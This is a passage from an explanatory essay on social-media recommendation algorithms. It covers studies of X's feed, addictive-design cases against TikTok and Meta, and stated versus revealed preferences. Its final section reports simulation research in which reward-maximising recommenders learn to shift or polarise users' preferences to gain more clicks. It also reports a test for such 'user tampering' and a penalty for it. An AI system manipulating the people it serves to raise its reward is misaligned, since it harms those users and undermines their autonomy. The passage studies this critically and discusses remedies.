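This account is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. The study recorded 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies. The published weights were also more than a year old when the researchers collected the feeds. Epstein and colleagues say that an experiment still has to test the mechanism. Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found only a slight tendency to do so, and only in Democrats' replies.

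Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. X did not answer a request for comment for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Bier replied in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, said it no longer did, and added that staff had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said that in July 2026 X began multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by a factor of about ten. Facebook had tried a similar correction in 2018, when it discounted comments between strangers. Outsiders can't check the size of X's improvement, but Bier had no obvious reason to admit to the problem.

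In the second study, the algorithm again matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. It was slightly aligned with Republicans' values, whereas in the first study it had been slightly misaligned even with theirs. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats see more posts on X that they disagree with, reply to them, and are then shown more. A simpler possibility is that the algorithm favours tradition and security for everyone, which would suit Republicans better even if nobody replied to anything. The posts that drew the most engagement across the whole platform also matched Republicans' values better, so the algorithm could have learned the pattern from overall engagement. Epstein told 404 Media that it was too early to say which explanation was right.

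A mismatch in values doesn't prove that people dislike their feeds. Someone who ranks caring as their top value may still want to read about border security a month before an election. The participants thought their feeds matched their values more closely than they actually did, which could mean that they were fairly content or that they hadn't noticed the mismatch.

### Is a survey answer truer than a click?

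A sceptic can object that both studies only compare what people say with what they do, and that people flatter themselves in surveys. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* also based their judgements partly on what they thought other people should see, which is another reason for doubt. Someone who says in a survey that she doesn't want angry political tweets may enjoy them herself but want a calmer society.

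If people in the Twitter study were only trying to look respectable, however, they probably would not have been happy to keep tweets attacking their opponents. A general urge to give virtuous answers would also have raised or lowered the ratings of both feeds, because the survey mixed tweets from the two together. The urge could explain the result for political tweets only if it applied specifically to the kind that the algorithm favours. That is possible, since those tweets were angrier, but it is a narrower claim than that surveys are unreliable.

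The study of X further tests whether stated values are empty talk, because it records both what people said they valued and how they behaved. Their stated values predicted which accounts they followed, which posts they liked and, most accurately, which posts they reposted. Following and reposting are public, so some of this may be for show too. But replies did not fit the pattern, so anyone who trusts behaviour over surveys still has to decide which behaviour to trust.

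Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared two news recommenders, one trained on what people actually wanted to read and the other on what they would ideally want to read. The training data came from 898 people, who rated each of 52 articles on both measures. A new group of 6,488 people then rated some articles and received either a recommendation from one of the two systems or a random article. Everyone had to read the article they were given.

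For 2,504 people, the two recommenders would have picked different articles. The "actual" system leaned towards a celebrity paternity scandal and the "ideal" one towards tips on personal finance. Here is how their readers responded:

| Response | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
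| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given their ideal article also said they would pay 19% more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that serving ideal preferences leaves users better off, but a sceptic can point out that everything in the table except the first row is a survey response, and nobody paid any money. People favoured the scandal in the only real choice they made, and they enjoyed it more.

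The platforms provide evidence that doesn't depend on asking people. According to Milli and colleagues, specialists at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop agreed that adding predicted survey answers to a ranking formula can improve retention. Retention is a measure of behavior, although compulsive users come back too. Most of the alternative rankings tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) increased the time people spent on X but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit.

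A feed that served only ideal preferences would probably be duller, but the sceptic's objection doesn't justify ranking by replies. When someone's values match their follows, likes and reposts but not their replies, the simplest explanation is that people often reply to disagree.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Surveys and clicks would not reveal a shift in users' preferences. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested whether X's ranking changes political opinions. In summer 2023, they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either For you or Following, for seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished the study then answered questions about policy and current events.

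Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Randomly assigning them to a feed therefore created two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users, compared with leaving it off. The other measured the effect of switching it off for ranked-feed users, compared with leaving it on. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

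| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | **+5.2** | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | **+4.7** | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | **+5.5** | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | **+7.4** | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | **+3.7** | +0.2 |

The effects in bold are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and news, switching on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching off moved them by a negligible 0.02 SD. The switching-off group was three times as large, so a shortage of participants can't explain its result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side, or how satisfied they were with life. The shift in opinions came mainly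 from Republicans and independents, and Democrats hardly moved.

The content of the feeds may explain the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Before Elon Musk bought the company, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* found that Twitter's algorithm favoured the mainstream right in six of the seven countries examined, so the slant alone doesn't show that Musk ordered it.

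Gauthier and colleagues think the change persists because of the accounts people follow. Suppose Ben has always used the Following tab. He switches to For you, sees posts from an unfamiliar conservative activist, enjoys them and follows the account. If he later returns to the Following tab, the activist's posts will appear there too. Consistent with this explanation, after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had never switched it on.

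However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, as Ben does. The people whose opinions changed only switched it on, and those who switched it off had been using it since before the study began. The claim that the change lasts combines results from these two groups, which may differ. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. A person who likes to be in control might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

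Follows are probably not the whole explanation either. Only about 10% of users who had been using the ranked feed followed any account the researchers classed as conservative. Opinions may also persist without reminders. Someone persuaded by a feed that a prosecution is unfair has no particular reason to drop that view when the feed changes.

Despite these doubts, the experiment affects how the other studies should be interpreted. The 2020 Facebook study only switched the algorithm off, so its finding of no effect on opinions doesn't rule out that the algorithm had already changed them. The comparisons by Milli and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues treat the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice. If the algorithm has influenced which accounts people follow, it has also shaped the chronological feed, and comparing the two feeds probably understates the effect of ranking.

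The effect on users' autonomy is hard to judge. These users chose which accounts to follow, and changing one's mind after reading something is not a loss of autonomy. Many might stand by their new opinions if asked. But they formed those opinions in a feed that had removed more than half of the news organisations' posts without notifying them, which comes close to hidden steering that is incompatible with autonomy. The experiment didn't test whether people would have kept their new follows and opinions had they known.

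The Following tab also protects users less than it seems to, because it lets them remove the ranking but not the accounts that the ranking led them to follow. In terms of the value basin, switching to it may no longer bring a person back to where they started. To undo the change, Ben would have to remember which accounts he found himself and which the algorithm showed him. X could help by marking the latter in his list.

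## TikTok and Instagram: compulsive use and the law

Ben might stand by the opinions he picked up on X even if he learned how he came by them. But people who mean to put the phone down at eleven and are still scrolling TikTok at one in the morning would say they regret it. In 2026, regulators and a jury took up this problem of compulsive use, mostly in cases against TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook.

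Loss of control shows in the gap between people's plans and their behaviour, and in their failed attempts to close it. Long hours alone don't show it. Suppose Ana and Ben each spend two hours a night on TikTok, so TikTok's daily figures are the same for both. Ben looks forward to it all day and plans to do the same tomorrow. Ana intends to watch for only twenty minutes each time, and has deleted and reinstalled the app twice this month. She may still enjoy the videos as much as Ben does.

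### How an app removes the places to stop

When a magazine or television episode ends, people have to do something to continue, and some stop instead. Endless scrolling removes that stopping point by loading new posts before the user reaches the bottom. Autoplay starts the next video unless she decides to stop it. Notifications bring her back after she has put the phone away.

Fast personalisation makes a user less likely to use the remaining stopping points. A dull video is a good moment to leave, and a system that learns her tastes quickly will show her fewer dull videos. Short videos speed up the learning because she finishes or skips one every few seconds.

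Stopping points can matter a great deal even if the videos stay the same. Suppose that after each video Ana has a 1% chance of noticing the time and leaving. On average she will watch 1/0.01 = 100 videos. Now suppose the app also shows an end-of-page screen after every tenth video, and she has a 25% chance of leaving there. She watches about 9.56 videos per page, allowing for the times she leaves partway through, and she goes on to the next page with probability 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, or about 0.68. Her average session is then:

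9.56 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 30 videos

With these invented numbers, removing the end-of-page screens more than triples the length of her session, even though the videos are no better. In the two-selves model, the extra viewing would come from the impulsive self.

Official and press accounts often describe the effect in terms of the brain. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) refers to an "autopilot mode", and a lecturer quoted in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) says that unpredictable rewards trigger the dopamine system. These descriptions don't help much to distinguish Ana from Ben, because food and music also engage the dopamine system, and Ben's brain may respond to the videos just as hers does. Experiments that offer people a way to restrict their own use are more informative.

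### How much use comes from weak self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants chose binding limits on their own phone use, and the researchers also estimated how much less people would use social media if they had perfect self-control.

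The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, a tool for setting daily limits, which reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. They also paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So social media use is partly a habit, which weakens when people use the apps less. Participants took little account of this when choosing how much to use them.

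To estimate how much phone use comes from weak self-control, the economists modelled a person who plans her use in advance and then feels an extra temptation when the moment comes. They chose the strength of the temptation to match the experimental results. When they then set it to zero, predicted use fell by 31%. If Ana were average, weak self-control would account for about 37 minutes of her two hours.

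The 31% estimate depends on the model and its assumption that people's plans reflect what they really want. The 22-minute figure was measured directly. It is about half as large, but it probably understates the problem because people can set their limits too loosely. By either figure, most use does not come from a failure of self-control. The experiment changed people's tools but not their feeds, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from ranking or autoplay. It also didn't measure TikTok use.

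### Users who would prefer that nobody used the app

People can also be stuck on an app without any weakness of will. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid and asked to do.

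| Average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave while other students stayed | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The average TikTok user values a month on the app at $59 if everyone else stays, but would pay $28 to have everyone on campus leave, themselves included. The first figure alone would wrongly suggest that users are better off because TikTok exists. Together, the two figures imply that being the only one without TikTok is 59 + 28 = $87 worse for a user than nobody having it. Non-users, who already live without the app, put that loss at $67, a lower figure, as one would expect of people who chose to stay off it. By the paper's estimate, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if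 the app did not exist.

These students are at the same stage of life, on campuses where everyone knows what everyone else has watched, so they may feel left out more keenly than other people do. Some may also have been expressing disapproval of social media in general. Even so, the result shows a weakness of retention as a measure. Every one of these students could return to TikTok every day and still wish it didn't exist. They could also be using it exactly as much as they plan to, in which case a time limit would not help them.

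### Wanting to stop

The philosophical case against compulsive feeds rests on second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Brown argues that a person's true self consists of the desires she endorses, even when she fails to follow them, so she isn't being herself when she gives in to a bad habit day after day. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents and would rather paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. An employer who looked only at her attendance record would think she loved the law, much as a platform might conclude that Ana loves TikTok.

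But people also regret drinking a third glass of wine or staying up until three with a thriller, and they don't think the novelist took away their autonomy. Regret is also a skewed judgment, because it comes when the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left. Ana's disapproval may not even be her own, since many people feel guilty about screen time because others say they should. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic objection to Harry Frankfurt's account in 1975. Second-order desires are only more desires, so it is not obvious why Ana's wish not to want the videos should count for more than her wish to watch them.

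The experiments address part of this objection. People who set limits on their phones did so before the evening in question, so their choices were not hindsight. They kept the limits for weeks, which shows more than a passing sense of guilt. The thriller also differs from the feed because it ends, and its author does not rearrange the chapters to suit one reader's moments of weakness.

Watson's objection is harder to meet, especially given Frankfurt's own example of a willing addict, who could not stop taking a drug but was glad to be addicted. A feed that made its users compulsive and also led them to approve of their compulsion would produce willing addicts, and a test based only on endorsement would not detect a problem. Autonomy therefore also has to cover how people acquire their desires. The endorsement test is enough for Ana, who keeps trying to stop. Regret alone would be weak evidence,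 but she has made a plan, tried to keep to it, and failed on an app built without stopping points. That is a loss of autonomy, though how much of it TikTok caused is a separate question.

### What the law asks

The legal cases of 2026 each answer a slightly different question, and few have reached a final decision.

| Case | What the authority has to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
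| EU: TikTok's addictive design (February) | Inadequate risk assessment or ineffective safeguards | Preliminary finding |
| EU: addictive design of Facebook and Instagram (July) | The same | Preliminary finding |
| EU: TikTok's recommender system (November) | The same | Preliminary finding |
| Los Angeles: Meta and YouTube (March) | Negligence that harmed a particular person | Jury verdict, open to appeal |
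| Australia: right to opt out of the algorithm | Nothing about harm; users would get a switch | Proposed law |

The European cases fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their design, including the design of their recommenders. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A company can therefore break the law by failing to assess its risks thoroughly enough, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, doesn't have to prove that TikTok made anyone ill.

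If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Tech Policy Press' *The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk* cites reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

### Addictive design: the February and July findings

On 6 February the Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Neither sign is conclusive, since someone who is happy with their use may open the app as often as someone who uses it compulsively. But few people plan for a thirteen-year-old to watch videos at two in the morning, so night-time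 use is a better indicator than total hours.

The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. This fits the economic evidence, where the limits that worked were hard to override. If Ana can dismiss a reminder with a tap, she has to decide whether to stop when she is least likely to do so. The Commission wants TikTok to add real screen-time breaks, including at night, and to end endless scrolling "over time". TikTok told Tech Policy Press that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

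The case against Meta is much the same. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, Meta disregarded what it knew about minors' use at night. People could easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta turns on by default for teenagers, and its parental controls worked only for parents with the time and skill to learn them. The Commission wants autoplay and endless scrolling off by default on both services, and a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". Meta can inspect the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission makes any decision.

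Changing the default matters because most people keep it, though Ana could still turn autoplay back on. It is less clear whether the law allows the Commission to demand this change. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks but does not ban autoplay. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary published four days later, called the legal basis "contestable" and described the announcement as making more sense as strategy and symbolism. The EU is also preparing a separate law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to let consumers turn such features off, according to Isola.

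The Commission drew on internal company documents, the scientific literature and interviews with experts, but its announcements give no figures, so they don't show how many people use the apps compulsively or how much the proposed changes would reduce that number.

### Rabbit holes: the November finding

The finding of 6 November goes further, because it concerns how TikTok chooses videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed it was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos and the weight-loss trend known as SkinnyTok. Officials were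 concerned about people seeing hundreds or thousands of these videos in a row, although a single one is harmless to most people.

Suppose Ana lingers on a few diet videos after a bad day. TikTok shows her more, she watches some, and after a week she presses "not interested". According to the officials, the button stops working after a while, and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' choice to see less of something. In economic terms, Ana's revealed preference (what she watches) conflicts with her stated preference (what she tells the app), and TikTok follows the revealed one. In Shirali's model, such a button could spare users a lot of effort, but only if the system gives the signal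 enough weight.

Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok and the Commission disagree about how many diet videos a user sees in the weeks after she asks for fewer, which an audit could settle. The Commission has understandably kept its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, but this prevents outsiders from checking the result.

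TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment gives the Commission some support. Isola found that the company acknowledges the danger of "Concentrated Content", its term for similar videos that break no rules but may harm people who see them repeatedly. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of such videos. TikTok doesn't say in the assessment how many similar videos in a row are too many.

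TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't indicate whether those models work. As Isola notes, it doesn't measure whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people had adopted them, not by whether those people's feeds changed.

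TikTok once had a better way to measure the effect of such a safeguard, but using it caused a scandal. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg. According to the document, TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure how the change affected engagement. The change was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The users who didn't receive it included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the change would have made a difference to him.

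Many recommender specialists want platforms to use holdout groups like this one more often, and without one a company can't tell whether a safeguard works. The objection is that TikTok withheld a protection from children to measure how much it reduced engagement. A short trial that tracked distress and stopped as soon as the safeguard proved useful would have been easier to defend.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal. That would be a drastic change, because users actively respond to few of the videos they see, whereas every video produces a viewing time. Without viewing time, TikTok would have far less information about people who never press anything, and their feeds would probably get worse. Letting an explicit request override viewing time on the same subject would solve Ana's problem with much less harm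 to people's feeds.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. All the large platforms already mix quality filters into their rankings, so a company could argue that it does not rely "solely" on engagement and complies without changing anything.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for running addictive apps that harm young users. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* describes the trial as the first of its kind. The plaintiff, a young woman, had used both companies' apps since childhood. Her lawyers focused on the apps' design because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

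The plaintiff claimed negligence, so the jury had to decide whether the companies had failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure had been a substantial factor in harming her. Meta argued that her troubles had other causes, and YouTube argued that it is an entertainment service, not a social network. Both companies rejected the verdict and planned to appeal.

Unlike the European cases, a negligence claim requires a causal link to one person's injury. But the twelve jurors only had to find that link more likely than not, and they based their verdict on one person's history, not a controlled experiment. The verdict is consistent with the studies in which ranking changes hardly affect average well-being, since an app can seriously harm a few people while leaving most unharmed. It doesn't show how many others were harmed or which feature was to blame.

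### Australia's switch

Australia's "my feed, my way" plan would require platforms to let users opt out of the algorithm and see posts from friends, family and the pages they follow. For adults, the plan leaves aside the question of harm, but it would also make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders, and fine those that fail. Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University quoted by eNCA, doubts that many people will opt out. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could.

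That is far below the 78% who set limits on their phones in the American experiment. The samples and questions differ, but the two figures are compatible, because someone can like what the algorithm picks and still want less of it. A time limit that can't be dismissed with a tap would help that person more than a switch that removes the recommendations. The switch would suit people who dislike what the algorithm picks, such as Ana with her diet videos. It would do little for the students who wanted TikTok gone, because each of them would be turning off the recommendations alone.

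## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling TikTok still wants to use it less, but a recommender could also change what people want. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm maximising clicks can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", which can get more clicks than just finding posts people like. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supported it. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations.

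### The next click and the next thirty

Many rankers estimate how a user will respond to one post and ignore what happens afterwards. Researchers call such systems myopic. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to maximise the total reward over many steps, such as the number of clicks a user makes in a month.

Suppose Ana clicks on half of the local news posts she sees and on 30% of the quarrels. Each quarrel she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%, while her interest in local news stays the same. With these invented numbers, her expected clicks are:

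| Posts shown | Only local news | Only quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 24.9 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows Ana local news every time. A system rewarded for her clicks over ten posts does better by showing her quarrels. It gives up 0.3 expected clicks on the first two posts and gains 2.2 on the last seven. It can learn this without a concept of Ana's tastes, because in training it tries many sequences on many users, and the sequences that start with quarrels get more clicks overall.

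Myopic systems can change tastes too, but only as a side effect. If Ana had started with a 60% chance of clicking on quarrels, the myopic system would have shown her nothing else, and her interest would still have risen to 90%. The worry about reinforcement learning is that a system will give up clicks now because changing the user will bring more clicks later.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause such a shift by altering what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. The shift can also be desirable. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its later data by making collisions rarer, as its designers intended.

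An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm learns to behave as though the incentive weren't there. Myopic training should hide it, because nothing in the training connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's user. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is with a game in which an algorithm plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards, with the moves renamed:

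| | Takes now | Invests now |
|---|---|---|
| Took last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, so a myopic algorithm should always take. But always investing earns 0 per round, while always taking earns −0.5. Investing corresponds to showing Ana quarrels she doesn't yet like.

Ordinary myopic algorithms almost always took, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of an algorithm learn in parallel and the worst-performing fifth are regularly replaced with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but copies that happened to invest tended to score better, so selection spread them, and large populations often ended up investing. Even without this selection, a simple algorithm that learned only from immediate rewards kept investing 80–90% of the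 time in three runs out of five, because its current move tended to match its previous one, so investing tended to coincide with the better rewards.

The same happened in a simulated news service where each article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed their readers more, though only above 60%. Drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is that changing the training method increased it.

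One remedy was to keep moving the algorithms between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own investments. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

A ranker may predict only the next response, but companies use A/B tests to select whichever version raises engagement over several weeks. Each version usually has the same users throughout the test, so it benefits if it changes them in ways that raise engagement. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, and choosing between two versions at a time is much weaker selection than the kind they studied. Still, a platform can't rule out the problem just because its ranker predicts only the next response.

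### A test for user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, separate the opportunity to manipulate users from its use. Tampering is "learnable" if recommendations can affect users' opinions in a way that raises the system's reward. To decide whether a system "exploits" this opportunity, they compare two policies, meaning rules that pick a recommendation in each situation:

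- the policy that the system actually learned;
- the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations cannot alter preferences.

If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system exploits user tampering. A system trained on ten posts would show Ana local news in a world where her interest in quarrels stayed at 30%, but it shows her quarrels in the original example, so it fails the test. The myopic system shows her local news in both worlds and passes.

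The definition is useful because it doesn't require attributing intentions to an algorithm. But it also covers influence that people welcome, such as when a music service gradually introduces jazz to listeners who wanted to explore it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation in which a system recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This assumption simplifies the findings of real studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

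Tampering can increase the expected number of clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the left-wing user's interest in left-wing articles by 1.2 (an invented figure), so that four are enough to reach the 75% limit. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks, while four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would bring 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9.

The researchers used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and treated partisan users it hadn't encountered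 in training the same way. It gave centrists what they liked, since no article could polarise them. If preferences were fixed, the system would have little reason to show left-wing users so many right-wing articles, so the policy fits the definition of exploitation.

A crude alternative got about as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy even though others did about as well. But about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarised users too, and probably got some of its clicks that way. This weakens the objection that systematic tampering gained the system very little.

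The simulation had five users in training and one hand-written rule for how opinions change. It shows that a standard algorithm can find a way to polarise people if doing so increases its reward. It can't show whether polarising people would increase the reward in real feeds, or whether an algorithm would find a way to do it among millions of posts.

### Measuring how far a feed moves its users

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it.

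They describe a user's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, u, and each item as another vector, x. The item's value to the user is u · x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If Ana's preferences for local news and quarrels are (0.8, 0.6), an item that is all quarrel, (0, 1), is worth 0.6 to her. A report on a shouting match at the city council, (0.6, 0.8), is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

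Nobody can observe these vectors in real people, so the method estimates them from behaviour:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences. An assumed rule, in which people are likelier to choose items they value more, turns the estimates into predicted choices, and training improves the match with the real ones.
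3. Let the new recommender make an offer to a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add it to the user's history, and estimate the preferences again.
4. Repeat this many times to see where the recommender would take its users.

The rule assumed in step 2 is a weak point, because the network will infer the wrong preferences if people don't follow it. But it would also predict their choices less accurately, which a company could notice.

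The next problem is deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead list a few "safe" changes and penalise a recommender for straying from them. These safe changes form a trust region, a term from the paper's first version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). The two baselines are the user's initial preferences and "natural" shifts, meaning how preferences would change if the user saw random recommendations. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender.

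The distance between the preferences that a feed produces and the safe ones is:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(feed) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. The formula measures how much more the chosen items are worth to the user under the preferences the feed has given her than under those she would otherwise have had. Suppose months of quarrels have changed Ana's preferences to (0.28, 0.96), whereas with random posts they would have stayed at (0.8, 0.6). Each quarrel she picks is now worth 0.96 to her, and an engagement measure would count only that value. The quarrel would otherwise have been worth 0.6, so it adds 0.36 to the distance, and ten quarrels add 3.6.

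The researchers tested the method on simulated users. They scored each recommender on the total value of the chosen items, measured separately by the user's current preferences (which they treat as engagement), her initial preferences and her natural preferences. Their penalised policy learned to maximise all three scores.

| Policy | Current | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (myopic) | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
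| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised policy. On engagement alone, the long-horizon policy would have ranked first by a wide margin, but the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by the standards those users started with.

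The penalised policy's high score is less impressive because its training rewarded the same three measures that make up the score. The comparison between the other two policies is fairer, since both learned from engagement alone. The penalised policy had 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon policy, though the paper describes the loss as slight. A company already using the short-horizon policy would lose only about 8% of its engagement by switching to the penalised one.

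Carroll and colleagues built these users to be easy to manipulate. The users tended to adopt whatever preferences promised them more satisfaction, and their choices became more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them toward those tastes. The researchers acknowledge that users are not this easy to manipulate in every real setting, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

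They also trained recommenders on the learned model instead of the simulated users. The model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but gave the unpenalised one a score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might pick the better of two recommenders and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

A penalty of this kind gives the recommender an incentive to keep users close to the baseline, whatever the reason for a change. Krueger and colleagues wanted to avoid this. They usually prefer removing the incentive to change people to adding an incentive to keep them as they are, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

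### Earlier or later preferences

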